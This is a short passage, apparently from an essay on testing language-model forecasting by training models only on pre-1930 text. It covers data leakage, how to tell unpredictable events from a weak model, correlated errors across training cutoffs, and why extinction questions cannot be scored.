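Stricter control over the training text reduces leakage but would probably weaken the model's reasoning, because much less text survives from before 1930 than modern models learn from. If a model trained only on that text failed to predict events in 1955, researchers would have to work out whether the events were unpredictable or the model was weak. Its results on one-year questions would help, because a weak model should do badly on those too.

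Training models with different cutoff dates would provide more starting points, but the models would all be forecasting the same history. Models with cutoffs of 1925 and 1930 would both have to forecast the Second World War, and a single error about Germany could make hundreds of each model's answers wrong. Humanity has also survived to the present, whichever cutoff is used, so a model that always gave extinction a zero chance would score perfectly on that question.
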